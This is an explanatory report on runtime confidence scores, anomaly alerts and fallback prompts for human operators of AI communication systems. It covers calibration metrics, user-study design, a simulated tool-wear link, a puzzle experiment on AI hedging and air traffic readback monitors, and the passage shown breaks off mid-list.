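# Runtime uncertainty signals for human operators of safety-critical AI communication systems, and how they are tested

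## What the signals are and how they are tested on people

A runtime uncertainty signal is any indication, given while an AI system is running, that its output may be wrong or ambiguous. Operators here include drivers, remote assistants, air traffic controllers, clinicians, mission supervisors and anyone else who receives the system's output and can act on it. They need these signals because AI systems often compress, translate, interpret or summarise information before a person sees it, and this can change the meaning while every technical indicator looks normal.

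In one example from *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, Hofer and Böhme (2024) compressed a photograph containing the printed number 2264-7668 with HiFiC, which uses a neural network to redraw fine detail when someone opens the file. The picture came out sharp, but the number now read 2254-7664. Google's text-recognition software also read the wrong digits. Ordinary JPEG compression to about the same file size left the digits hard to read, which at least gave viewers a reason not to rely on them.

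Every perfect copy of the compressed file decodes to 2254-7664, so the change did not happen in transit. Hofer and Böhme saw changes of this kind in all five neural compression schemes they tried. In their examples, a braking car lost its lit brake lights, and arrow-shaped traffic lights became round ones (a round green light usually lets drivers go in any direction). They searched 552 images for examples by eye and did not measure how often such changes happen, and compressors have developed further since 2024.

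### Why bit error rate misses a change of meaning

This damage is called semantic degradation, the loss or change of task-relevant meaning between source and receiver, even when the data arrive intact. It is a particular worry in semantic communication, which aims to preserve the meaning a task needs rather than every bit of the original message. Maric (2026), in *Semantic Communications*, gives the example of a vehicle that has to know a pedestrian is approaching. A short description is enough for that, and it takes up much less of a crowded radio channel than every pixel of the video would.

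In a typical system, a learned encoder at the sender compresses the input, and a learned decoder at the receiver reconstructs a sentence, an image or a decision from the result. Often both ends also share a knowledge base. Bit error rate is the share of transmitted bits that the receiver gets wrong. Engineers compute it by comparing the bits that enter the channel with the bits that come out, so it measures only errors in the channel. It can be zero even if the encoder drops a pedestrian before transmission, the decoder invents a detail afterward, or the two ends interpret the same code differently because they hold different versions of the knowledge base.

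In their February 2026 survey, *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues point out that attackers, as well as accidents, can change what messages mean without disturbing packet delivery or setting off a conventional alarm. Attackers can do this by tampering with the training data or the shared knowledge.

Text can also keep most of its meaning when some of its bits are wrong. In one test in *Semantic Ordered Statistics Decoding* (2026), an error-correction method left about 2.7% of data blocks wrong on a channel with bursts of errors, but the decoded text had an average similarity of 0.98 to the original, where 1 would be a match in meaning. That average could still hide a complete failure, since 49 perfect messages and one with a similarity of zero also average 0.98.

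How much meaning a message has lost depends on the task, and as Maric notes, researchers have no single accepted measure of it. *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, a survey by three Ericsson researchers (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026), uses the command "Book a flight to Montreal tomorrow" as an example. If the receiver recovers "Book a flight to Montreal", the sentence is fluent, and a measure that checks only the intent (book a flight) gives it full marks. The F1 score combines the share of recovered details that are right (1 of 1) with the share of original details that came through (1 of 2), and gives 0.67. A measure that requires the whole command to be right gives zero.

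Each of these measures requires comparison with the original command, which the receiver doesn't have at runtime. A runtime warning therefore has to be based on other information.

### A recommendation that nobody had tested

In their survey's list of open research directions, Zhang and colleagues write that systems in safety-critical fields such as driving, healthcare and mission planning must give operators confidence scores, semantic anomaly signals and fallback prompts, so that people can "identify and mitigate semantic degradation or ambiguity during runtime". They also want future benchmarks to measure perceived utility loss, semantic disagreement and the erosion of users' trust, with data from user studies or simulated evaluators. The passage does not define these measures. Utility loss probably means how much less useful people find the system when it fails to preserve meaning, and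 semantic disagreement probably means how often two parties interpret the same message differently.

The survey does not test this proposal. A simulated evaluator could easily count disagreements, but it could not show whether a tired clinician would notice one.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a related requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Under the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on the legal database EUR-Lex, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

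However, having a person work with an AI does not by itself make the pair safer. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, cites a preregistered meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, which warning signals are meant to improve.

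The first of the nine cases below covers a semantic radio link and a message experiment. The second is air traffic control readbacks, in which a pilot repeats an instruction so that the controller can check it. The next three are displays for drivers of automated cars, robotaxis that question remote staff, and alerts about unusual scenes on vessels and vehicles. The last four are machine translation of hospital discharge instructions, confidence scores for clinicians, robot and drone planners that ask before acting, and self-confidence reports for mission supervisors.

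### Confidence scores, anomaly signals and fallback prompts

A confidence score is a number or level, such as 0.9 or "high", that states how likely the system's output is to be correct. It can come from the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs, from a confidence estimate that the model writes out, or from a separate model. Tavakolian and colleagues call this last approach quality estimation. Engineers train a second network to predict the quality of a text without a reference version, and at runtime it scores the received text. Its scores may be unreliable for messages that differ from its own training data.

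Verbal confidence has problems too. Moghaddam and Alipour report work in which language models rarely hedged unless prompted to, and tended strongly towards overconfidence when prompted. Experiments with people linked those overconfident phrases to overreliance and more errors afterwards. The size of the effect will differ in newer models, but people's tendency to trust confident phrases probably changes more slowly than the models do.

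A semantic anomaly signal is an alert that the meaning of an input or output is unusual or inconsistent, however confident the system is. An old scanner fault shows the kind of error such an alert has to catch. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* reports that in July 2013 a Xerox machine produced a clean-looking copy of a construction plan with wrong floor areas. The machine's software, which used pattern matching and not AI, stored similar-looking patches of a page once and reused them, which in another document turned a 65 into an 85. Xerox later confirmed that the bug was eight years old. The digits on the plan were crisp, so readers could find the error only by comparing the numbers with the drawing. They noticed it because the copy gave one room about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it 14.

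Software can make a comparison of this general type. In what Tavakolian and colleagues call anchor similarity, the sender computes an embedding of the original sentence, which is a list of numbers that places sentences of similar meaning near one another, and transmits it along with the message. Call it e. The receiver computes the embedding ê of the sentence it has reconstructed and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

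r = (e · ê) / (|e| |ê|)

If r is near 1, the two sentences are close in meaning, as far as the embedding can measure. If r falls below a threshold τ, the system can raise an alert. The anchor uses bandwidth and can leak information about the message, and someone has to choose τ, which has no obviously right value. The check is also likely to be poor at catching errors like the one in the photograph, because two sentences that differ in a single digit tend to have nearly the same embedding.

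Perplexity, a simpler check, measures how improbable the received text is under a language model and requires no extra information from the sender. It will flag garbled text but miss fluent errors, such as "Book a flight to Toronto tomorrow" when the sender wrote "Montreal".

A fallback prompt is a question or request the system puts to a person when it will not proceed alone. For the flight, that might be "Which day do you want to travel?" Maric describes a similar exchange between machines, in which a receiver that is uncertain about a message requests a clarification or a better version from the transmitter. Unlike scores and alerts, prompts halt the work until somebody answers, so they are hard to ignore, but overusing them causes delays. The trigger is usually a threshold on a confidence score or an anomaly measure, so a system with high confidence in a wrong answer won't issue a prompt.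 The wording also matters, because if a prompt offers two options and both are wrong, the operator may choose the less bad one.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between a system's stated confidence and the observed share of its outputs that are correct. If a system gives 100 messages a calibrated score of 0.9, about 90 of them are right. If only 70 are right, the system is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and an operator who takes the score at face value expects 10 errors and gets 30. A calibrated score can still be no help in finding which messages are wrong.

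The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of outputs with similar scores, weighted by group size. For example, if one group of 100 messages has a gap of 0.20, and another 100 messages have a score of 0.6 and 60 of them are right, the second group's gap is zero and the error over all 200 messages is (0.20 + 0) / 2 = 0.10.

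Discrimination is how well a signal, or a person using it, separates correct outputs from wrong ones. A system that gives every message a score of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But if an operator only has time to check 20 messages out of 100, the score doesn't help them choose which ones, because wrong messages have the same score as correct ones. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant score has an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

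Suppose another system is also right 80% of the time, but gives 0.6 to every correct message and 0.5 to every wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, but its AUC is 1, and an operator who learns to check everything below 0.55 will catch every error. The Brier score, a popular measure that mixes the two properties, ranks these systems the wrong way round for our operator. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The system with the constant score gets 0.16, while the one that perfectly separates correct messages from wrong ones gets 0.178.

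Bad calibration is also easier to fix than a failure to distinguish correct messages from wrong ones. With enough recorded outcomes, engineers can relabel 0.6 as 1 and 0.5 as 0. Relabelling can't fix a constant score, because it contains no information about which messages are wrong. Good calibration alone therefore doesn't show that a score is useful for catching errors.

### When errors are rare, most alarms are false

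When degraded messages are rare, most alarms can be false even if the alarm has high sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of degraded messages that set off the alarm, and specificity is the share of intact messages that don't. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are degraded, and the alarm has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It goes off for 18 of the 20 degraded messages and for 5% of the 980 intact ones, which is 49. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, are real.

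An operator who investigates every alarm will therefore find nothing wrong nearly three times out of four. The absence of an alarm is quite informative, since only 2 of the 933 messages without one are degraded. Raising sensitivity to 100% only increases the share of real alarms from 27% to 29%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% helps much more, because false alarms drop to about 10 and roughly 65% of alarms are then real.

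The base rate, here 2%, matters as much as the alarm does. A 2% error rate gives researchers too few errors to study how people respond to them, so they often plant errors at a much higher rate. If half of the 1,000 messages in a study are degraded, the same alarm gives 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of alarms are real. Participants then reasonably learn to believe the alarm. At a 2% base rate, the same people might learn to dismiss it. A high catch rate in a study with many planted errors therefore reflects the study's mix of messages as well as the signal.

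### How a user study works

In a user study, people use a system with and without the signal, and researchers record what they do. The researchers must know each message's true meaning to tell a good decision from a lucky one.

To measure what the signal adds, a study needs a control condition in which participants use the same AI system with the signal switched off. A comparison with people who have no AI at all tests whether the system and signal help together, and a good system could produce that benefit even if the signal were worthless. A dummy signal that goes off at random is sometimes worth adding, since any alert may make people look harder for a while. To find out whether the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, the study also needs results for each of them alone.

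In a between-subjects design, each participant works under only one condition, and researchers compare the groups. In a within-subjects design, every participant works under all the conditions, and researchers compare each person's results across them. This mostly cancels out differences in skill, so the study needs fewer participants, which matters a great deal when they are pilots or surgeons. The drawback is carry-over, meaning that participants who have just run into a planted error start looking for more, whether or not they see a signal. Researchers vary the order of conditions between participants to spread this effect evenly, but that doesn't eliminate it.

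Lay participants are cheap to recruit and available in hundreds. Professionals are more expensive and harder to find, but they know which values are plausible, and they have habits and responsibilities that lay volunteers lack. Expertise can also change the result. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which senior clinicians gained almost nothing from AI advice in the sequential arrangement, where the clinician judges first and then sees the AI's output. Results from students are therefore better evidence of how readable a display is than of how an experienced consultant will use it.

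Researchers can test a signal in a simulator or in live operation. In a simulator, they can plant a dangerous error, repeat it identically for everyone and know the right answer, without anyone getting hurt. But participants also know that nobody will get hurt, and may take risks they would never take on a road. Sometimes the experiment involves no AI at all, and researchers script the "AI" outputs in advance. This gives them full control over the errors, but a real system might not make the same ones. In live operation the stakes are real, but errors are rare and researchers may never learn what a message actually meant.

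Most studies are also short. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, only 11 observed people and AI beyond a single episode. An hour-long study can't show whether an operator still reads the alerts in the third month of use.

### What counts as success

Decision accuracy is the share of cases in which the person's final decision is right, and it can be very misleading when errors are rare. In the example with 20 degraded messages in 1,000, an operator who accepts every message without reading it is right 98% of the time.

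Counting acceptances of correct and wrong outputs separately helps distinguish overreliance, which is accepting a wrong output, from underreliance, which is rejecting a correct one. Subtracting the acceptance rate for wrong outputs from the rate for correct ones gives a single figure for how well people tell them apart. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. The figures below are invented and cover 100 outputs, 80 of them correct.

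| | No signal | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptances of correct outputs (of 80) | 76 | 78 | 68 |
| Acceptances of wrong outputs (of 20) | 16 | 18 | 6 |
| Decision accuracy | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Overreliance | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 2.5% | 15% |
| Acceptance of correct minus acceptance of wrong | 15 points | 7.5 points | 55 points |

Accuracy hardly changes across the table, but that row alone doesn't show the signals' effects. Signal B prevents ten wrong acceptances and causes eight needless rejections, while signal A makes people slightly worse at telling good from bad. Whether B is worth having depends on the consequences of a needless rejection, which may be a five-second delay if somebody has to repeat a message, or a hazard if a vehicle has to stop in a live traffic lane.

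Response time is the time between the signal or message and the person's action. In automated vehicles, that action is often a takeover, the transfer of control from the automated system to a person, and a delay of seconds matters. A shorter response time isn't always better, because people can respond fastest by accepting a message without reading it.

Situation awareness is a person's perception and understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. One way to measure it is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask participants where the other vehicle was, what it was doing and where it will be in ten seconds. Workload is the mental and physical effort a task demands. In the standard questionnaire, NASA-TLX, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Both measures can reveal problems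 that the acceptance counts don't show. For example, an operator may catch more errors because of an alert but lose track of everything else on the screen while dealing with it.

Trust is an attitude that studies mostly measure by asking people, whereas reliance is how people act. Signal A in the table could well get higher trust ratings than no signal, since its users accept more outputs, both correct and wrong, and let through 18 wrong outputs instead of 16. A rise in trust is good only if people accept more correct outputs without accepting more wrong ones. The same problem affects the benchmark idea of Zhang and colleagues, who count erosion of trust among the harms to measure. Operators should trust a system less if it has started to garble meanings, so it would be a failure if their trust stayed level.

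There is some evidence that user ratings and performance diverge. Moghaddam and Alipour report that AI explanations increased people's acceptance of the AI's advice more than they improved joint results, and reduced overreliance only when they made the answer easy to check relative to the task. Designs that force people to think, for instance by having them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, reduced overreliance, but people liked them less. A developer who chose between interfaces on user ratings alone could easily have rejected the ones that reduced overreliance.

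## A semantic radio link and a message experiment with human receivers

Metal-cutting tools wear down, and in many small and medium-sized companies machine operators still judge by eye when to replace them. *Integrating Semantic Communication and Human Decision-Making* (Beck, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this judgement as its main example for a semantic radio link with a human receiver. Cameras photograph the tool, the link transmits a short description of it, and the operator uses the description to decide whether the tool can stay in use.

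The study simulated all of these operator decisions with a mathematical model of human judgement, so its results are predictions about people that still need to be tested.

### From the tool to the decision

Beck and colleagues treat the link as a chain of six quantities:

- **z** is the true state of the tool, worn or usable.
- **s** is the sensed signal, here one greyscale photograph from the side and one from the top.
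- **x** is the transmitted signal. A neural network at each camera reduces its photograph to 128 values.
- **y** is the received signal, which is x plus noise from the radio channel.
- **ν** (the Greek letter nu) is the presentation, meaning whatever the operator gets to see, such as "worn: 90%".
- **ẑ** is the operator's decision, which may differ from z.

Meaning can be lost before transmission if the photographs don't show the worn edge or the encoder discards it. Radio noise can then distort the signal, and after reception the decoder can make an error or the operator can misread its output.

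In exchange for these risks, the semantic link uses far less bandwidth. Conventional digital transmission of the photographs took about 3 million channel uses per camera, roughly 23,400 times as many as the semantic link. At low signal strength, conventional transmission also needed much more power for the same accuracy.

### How the link produces a confidence score

With only 128 values per camera, the encoder has to leave most of the photograph out. Beck and colleagues train it to maximise the mutual information between the true state and the received signal:

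I(z;y) = H(z) − H(z|y)

H(z) is the entropy of z, a measure of how uncertain the receiver is about the tool before any message arrives. H(z|y) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. If half of all tools are worn, H(z) is 1 bit. If every message then leaves the receiver 90% sure of one answer, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the message has delivered 0.53 bits. Information about the photograph's lighting and background counts only if it helps to tell worn tools from usable ones.

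To compute H(z|y) exactly, engineers would need the true probability of each state given the received signal, p(z|y), which is usually intractable. The decoder therefore learns an approximation, q(z|y). In training, it incurs a loss of −ln q for the probability it gave to the state that turned out to be true. A probability of 0.9 for the true state costs 0.11, while a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are very expensive. The average of this loss, L, is the cross-entropy, and reducing it raises a guaranteed minimum for the mutual information:

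I(z;y) ≥ H(z) − L

For each tool, the decoder outputs a probability for every possible state, such as 0.9 for worn and 0.1 for usable, and an interface can display these directly as confidence scores. In principle, training favors accurate probabilities, since L is lowest when q equals p. But neural networks are often overconfident, and Beck and colleagues measured the accuracy of decisions, not the calibration of q. The scores also depend entirely on y, so if neither photograph shows the damage, the decoder may well report a high probability that the tool is usable.

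### Simulated operators and the right level of detail

The simulated operator follows the Generalized Context Model, a well-established psychological model in which people classify a new case by comparing it with cases they remember. The probability that it judges a tool to be worn is

P(worn | ν) = (total similarity to remembered worn tools) / (total similarity to all remembered tools)

Similarity is e^(−γd), where d is the distance between two presentations, weighted toward the features that get more attention, and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The model then chooses each answer at random with the probability it has calculated for that answer, as people often do. This is less accurate than always choosing the most likely answer. If a tool has an 80% chance of being worn, always answering "worn" is right 80% of the time, but answering "worn" in only 80% of such cases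 is right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

Beck and colleagues gave the simulated operator either the decoder's probabilities or raw features from the decoder's last hidden layer. The raw features were either the 5, 10, 20 or 40 most important ones or all of them (1,024 for the tools). They can hold more information about the tool than the probabilities, because the decoder computes the probabilities from them. Besides 1,632 labelled tools, the simulations used handwritten digits, small colour photographs, spoken commands and city sounds.

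With about 1,000 or more remembered cases, the simulated operator did best with the plain probabilities. With raw features, accuracy rose as the number shown increased to about 40. Going from about 40 features to all of them improved accuracy slightly for digits and more clearly for colour photographs, but reduced it for tools and both kinds of sound. Beck and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, in which a model with a limited memory and very many features picks up chance resemblances.

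The ranking reversed when the simulated novice remembered very few cases: it did better with raw features than with probabilities. Beck and colleagues also simulated stress by making the model ignore all but a few features. When it used only the least important ones, the five-feature presentation held up best because it already excluded the less important features.

They conclude that matching the level of detail to the receiver's capacity mattered more than sending more relevant information. Their mathematics shows why the two can conflict. The cross-entropy of the operator's decisions is

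H(z) − I(z;ν) + mismatch

where the mismatch is the average gap (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) between what the presentation really implies about the tool and what the operator concludes from it. Extra detail can increase I(z;ν), but if it also confuses the operator, the mismatch can grow by more.

The result is plausible, but it depends partly on the choice of model. The Generalized Context Model can't process photographs, so the study couldn't include the obvious alternative of showing the operator the picture. A real machinist may spot a chipped edge at a glance in an image that holds far more than 1,024 numbers. The simulated operator also had to answer every time and couldn't reject a message or ask for another photograph, the responses a runtime warning is supposed to prompt.

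Beck and colleagues note that the decoder's accuracy effectively caps the accuracy of the whole chain. An operator who sees only "worn: 90%" has nothing to check it against, so the presentation with the best simulated accuracy also leaves a person least able to notice a mistake by the decoder. Beck and colleagues suggest that richer features could help when something unexpected happens, and they say that experiments with human participants are still necessary.

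### Other warnings a link can compute

A receiver can also condense the decoder's probabilities into one number. *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026) computes such a score for the link's automatic controller, which has no access to the original image or its true label. For N possible answers with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the paper's score is

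1 + (Σ p ln p) / ln N

The certainty score is 1 when the decoder is certain and 0 when all answers are equally likely. For our tool, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.53. A controller can use that number directly, but an operator could easily think it means the answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. An interface for people should probably show the probability of 0.9 instead.

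Scores can also apply to parts of a message. *Domain-Generalized Adaptive Semantic Communication for Collaborative Perception* (2026) rates each received piece by combining the importance the sender assigned to it, the strength of the radio signal and the piece's predicted uncertainty. The receiver uses these ratings to choose which pieces to learn from as conditions change. A display could use similar ratings to mark the doubtful part of a message.

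Zhang and colleagues propose attaching confidence information to every output, derived from calibrated uncertainty or from disagreement between decoders. To measure disagreement, the receiver runs two or more decoders on the same signal and compares their results. This could expose a detail that one decoder invented. It is much less likely to reveal a detail the encoder left out, because none of the decoders received it.

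Their survey also charts results for a safeguard threshold τ, the minimum text quality that a framework by Liang and others is meant to guarantee. The chart compares thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with DeepSC, an earlier text system without security measures. It measures quality with one-word BLEU, which is mainly the share of words in the received text that also occur in the original. If "Book a flight to Montreal tomorrow" arrives as "Book a flight to Toronto tomorrow", five of the six words match, so the message scores 0.83 and passes all three thresholds. Calculating BLEU also requires the original text, which the receiver doesn't have at runtime, so it would have to rely on an estimate.

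Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Reliable Semantic Communication* that even when average quality is good, a few badly distorted messages can account for most of the failures users notice. One remedy is for the receiver to estimate the quality of each message and request a retransmission when it is poor. Retransmission takes time and bandwidth, and this remedy doesn't help if the estimator fails to detect the distortion.

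In September 2026, Huang, Lin and colleagues, in *Embodied Semantic Communication for Collective Autonomous Agents*, proposed a measure of "semantic reliability" for teams of robots and vehicles. Under their proposal, engineers should be able to measure, calibrate and update this reliability while the system runs, because a score that was accurate in one environment may be inaccurate in another. If reliability is too low, the system should pause, verify the message or call in a person. The proposal leaves open how to estimate reliability, when to recalibrate it and how it should guide these responses.

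Huang and colleagues illustrate the need for clarification with a worker who asks a coworker for the "blue component on the shelf". The coworker can fetch it if there is only one, but has to ask for the model number if there are several. An experiment published the same month tested what happens when an AI partner picks one and says nothing.

### Five versions of the same message

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people in the UK judge messages from an AI partner in a puzzle task. The messages could be misunderstood because a description can fit more than one object. The experiment did not involve a radio link.

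Two partners have to rebuild a pattern of four pieces. Only the Helper, a person, sees the pattern, and only the Worker, an AI model, sees the 24 similar-looking pieces. The Helper might ask for "the pink spiral piece" without knowing that there are two, one clockwise and one counter-clockwise. The Worker places a piece and reports back, often repeating the Helper's own vague words, which makes the report read as a confirmation even when the piece is wrong.

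The researchers took recorded games in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the Worker and the Helper couldn't see the board. Participants read each conversation from the Helper's side up to one of the Worker's messages. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely the piece was to be correct and how confident the Worker sounded. Then they chose whether to proceed, have the piece changed, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Each person saw only one of five conditions, with 41 to 43 people in each:

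- **Generic:** the Worker's original message.
- **Described:** the original message plus a precise description of the piece the Worker had placed.
- **Hedged:** the described message, with an expression of uncertainty added to about half of the wrong placements. The researchers used the answer key to decide where to put it, so they call this an oracle.
- **Self-hedged:** the described message with the same expression of uncertainty, placed according to the model's own uncertainty.
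- **Visible board:** the original message, with the Worker's board in view.

For the self-hedged condition, the researchers asked the model in a separate call to distribute probability over the 24 pieces, and computed the entropy of that distribution. They added the hedge whenever the entropy was above 1.34 nats, slightly less than the entropy of an even split between four pieces. With this threshold, the hedge appeared about as often as the model made mistakes. A real product could hedge in the same way, since the method doesn't require the answer key.

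| | Generic | Described | Hedged (oracle) | Self-hedged | Visible board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated chance of being correct (0–100) | 77.6 | 67.3 | 56.1 | 61.5 | 53.7 |
| Rated confidence of the Worker (0–100) | 85.5 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 83.3 |
| Rating of correct minus rating of wrong placements | −0.1 | 16.8 | 27.7 | 8.8 | 26.6 |
| Acceptance of correct placements | 79.0% | 78.6% | 73.7% | 60.1% | 64.8% |
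| Acceptance of wrong placements | 78.3% | 57.1% | 36.4% | 50.2% | 30.1% |
| Acceptance of correct minus acceptance of wrong (points) | 0.7 | 21.5 | 37.3 | 10.0 | 34.8 |

Only about 36% of the placements were correct, but with the generic message participants still accepted nearly four in five and couldn't tell correct placements from wrong ones. At these rates, roughly 64% of the placements they accepted were wrong, the same share as if they had accepted them at random.

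The precise description is the most practical improvement in the table. It needs no estimate of uncertainty and added about five words on average. With it, people accepted wrong placements 21 points less often and accepted correct ones almost as often as before. It let them compare the piece the Worker had placed with the piece they wanted. The Worker sounded just as confident, so people were responding to the content of the message rather than its tone.

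### Whether the hedge helped people find errors

The oracle's hedges improved error detection to about the level of people who could see the board. Compared with the described condition, which used the same descriptions without hedges, acceptance of wrong placements fell from 57% to 36%, while acceptance of correct ones fell only from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be chance. If the hedges had only made people more cautious, acceptance of correct and wrong placements would have fallen alike. The evidence is weaker than for the description, because the fall in wrong acceptances was only just significant (p = 0.049) and the gain in discrimination was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons.

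The oracle also made the task unusually easy. It flagged 36 wrong placements and no correct ones, so every hedge marked an error, although participants didn't know that. They still accepted 34% of the flagged placements.

The self-hedge used the same words and made the Worker sound just as unsure, but it had a very different effect. Acceptance of wrong placements fell by 7 points compared with the description alone, and acceptance of correct ones fell by 18, which is consistent with a general loss of confidence. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the study doesn't prove that the self-hedge is worse than no hedge, but it gives no sign of a benefit. The self-hedge did significantly worse than the oracle, with discrimination 27 points lower.

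A breakdown by type of placement suggests where the damage came from:

| Acceptance | Described | Self-hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong placement, with hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Correct placement, with hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong placement, no hedge | 56% | 62% |
| Correct placement, no hedge | 69% | 72% |

False alarms led participants to reject many correct placements. Where the hedge was absent, acceptance of wrong placements rose slightly, perhaps because some participants took its absence as reassurance. These subgroups are small, and the rise may be noise.

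The self-hedge performed badly because it contained almost no information. Of the 42 placements it flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong, but about 64% of all placements were wrong, so flagging placements at random would have done nearly as well. On the turns from which the researchers drew the study material, the model's stated belief had an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance. The self-hedged condition was therefore close to a test of a dummy signal, and we can't infer from it how people would respond to a moderately accurate hedge. It does show that people react to a hedge whether or not it is accurate, since the wording doesn't reveal how the system chose where to put it.

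### Why the model's uncertainty missed the errors

Across 554 placements by GPT-4.1, the probabilities that the model assigned to its own output gave an average confidence of 97%, although only 53% of the pieces were right. Asking for a separate distribution over the pieces lowered the average confidence to 55% and the expected calibration error from 0.44 to 0.15. But the AUC rose only from 0.644 to 0.648, so the scores were hardly better at identifying the wrong pieces.

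Poelitz and colleagues then varied the source of the ambiguity. First they made the instructions less specific, going from a full description with a piece number to "Place the next piece." The error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and the entropy of the model's belief rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats. Next they kept the instruction fixed and added look-alike pieces. The error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the entropy barely changed. When the model was wrong, it tended to shift its belief to a single look-alike instead of dividing it between the candidates, and it was almost as confident as it had been in the right piece.

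Entropy is therefore reasonably good at flagging vague instructions but poor at flagging mistaken identity. Mistaken identity is more like the sharp but wrong digits in a compressed photograph, because the output gives no hint of an alternative.

Newer models didn't solve this. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, entropy separated wrong from correct placements with an AUC of 0.66 when the model received the board as an image, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4.1. The models also seldom used the other option, a fallback prompt. With images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. GPT-5 asked about twice as often on turns where the recorded Worker had chosen the wrong piece as on other turns (22% against 11%), but this difference mostly disappeared when it received the board as text.

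Participants judged recordings, so their choices did not affect the game and they never saw what a follow-up question would have produced. They were members of the public with nothing at stake. Their impressions of the interaction poorly reflected how well they did. They rated the generic messages smoothest, with an average of 4.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for the oracle's hedges and 3.0 for the visible board.

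The high error rate also makes the hedges look more useful than they would be if errors were rare. In the best case for GPT-5.5, a rule that hedged whenever entropy was at or above its median hedged 68% of wrong placements and 41% of correct ones. If only 20 of 1,000 messages were wrong and these rates stayed the same, the rule would hedge about 14 wrong messages and 402 correct ones. An operator would find a real error behind roughly one hedge in thirty.

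## Air traffic control readbacks checked by language models

In the puzzle experiment, people accepted fewer wrong placements when the Worker described exactly which piece it had placed. Aviation has long used a similar routine. An air traffic controller radios an instruction, the pilot repeats the safety-critical parts, and the controller corrects any mistake in this readback. Back-translation checks meaning in much the same way, by turning a translated text back into its original language.

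A correct readback can be worded very differently from the instruction. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, by Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, gives an example in which a controller tells "speed bird two zero zero zero" to contact the tower on "one one eight decimal seven zero zero". The pilot correctly replies "tower one eighteen seven speed bird two thousand". If the pilot had said "one eighteen one" instead, only one word of the reply would have changed, but the frequency would have been wrong.

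Readback errors are rare. Helmke and colleagues report that they occur in 1% to 2% of transmissions. In the 1990s, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, analysed 49 hours of tower tapes and found that fewer than 1% of 8,444 controller messages led to a communication error. Controllers sometimes fail to correct a wrong readback, which is called a hearback error. In older studies that Helmke and colleagues cite, controllers caught 90% of readback errors in en-route airspace, 63% in towers and 50% on approach.

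A correct readback doesn't guarantee a correct understanding. Before the 2024 runway collision at Tokyo's Haneda airport, a crew apparently mistook being told its place in the departure sequence for permission to enter the runway. The published radio transcript shows that the crew read the instruction back correctly, so a readback monitor would have had no error to flag.

### How software can flag a wrong readback

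A monitor transcribes the controller's instruction and the pilot's readback, extracts the callsign (the aircraft's radio name), commands and values from each, and compares them. If the controller clears a pilot to 7,000 feet and the pilot answers 8,000, the monitor alerts the controller, which is a semantic anomaly signal. The monitor has to ignore harmless differences, such as a missing unit, but catch "left" said in place of "right". It should also follow the rest of the conversation so that it doesn't distract the controller with alerts about mistakes they are already correcting.

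HAAWAII, a European research project, built such a monitor for Iceland's en-route airspace before today's language models, combining handwritten rules with machine learning. According to slides from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that funded the project, a check of 2,000 real exchanges found 87 readback errors. Based on figures from the German Aerospace Center, DLR (2023), the combined system caught 71 of them and raised 145 false alarms, so two alerts in three were false. In a separate trial, where six controllers made up difficult errors, the system detected 80% of them and only 11% of its alerts were false, probably in large part because errors were more common in that trial.

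### From detection to a corrected readback

Handwritten rules struggle with the many ways in which pilots shorten and reorder an instruction. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, a paper from May, use a language model for the comparison instead. Their monitor works on transcripts in six steps:

1. A small classifier, which the researchers trained on 2,456 exchanges, labels the readback as correct, incorrect, incomplete or non-standard.
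2. The classifier also measures how far the exchange lies from its training examples. Beyond a set distance, it changes the label to "unknown". This is meant for exchanges that aren't readbacks, such as a pilot reporting a heading because the controller asked for it.
3. The system retrieves up to four past exchanges for each label, choosing similar instructions with varied readbacks.
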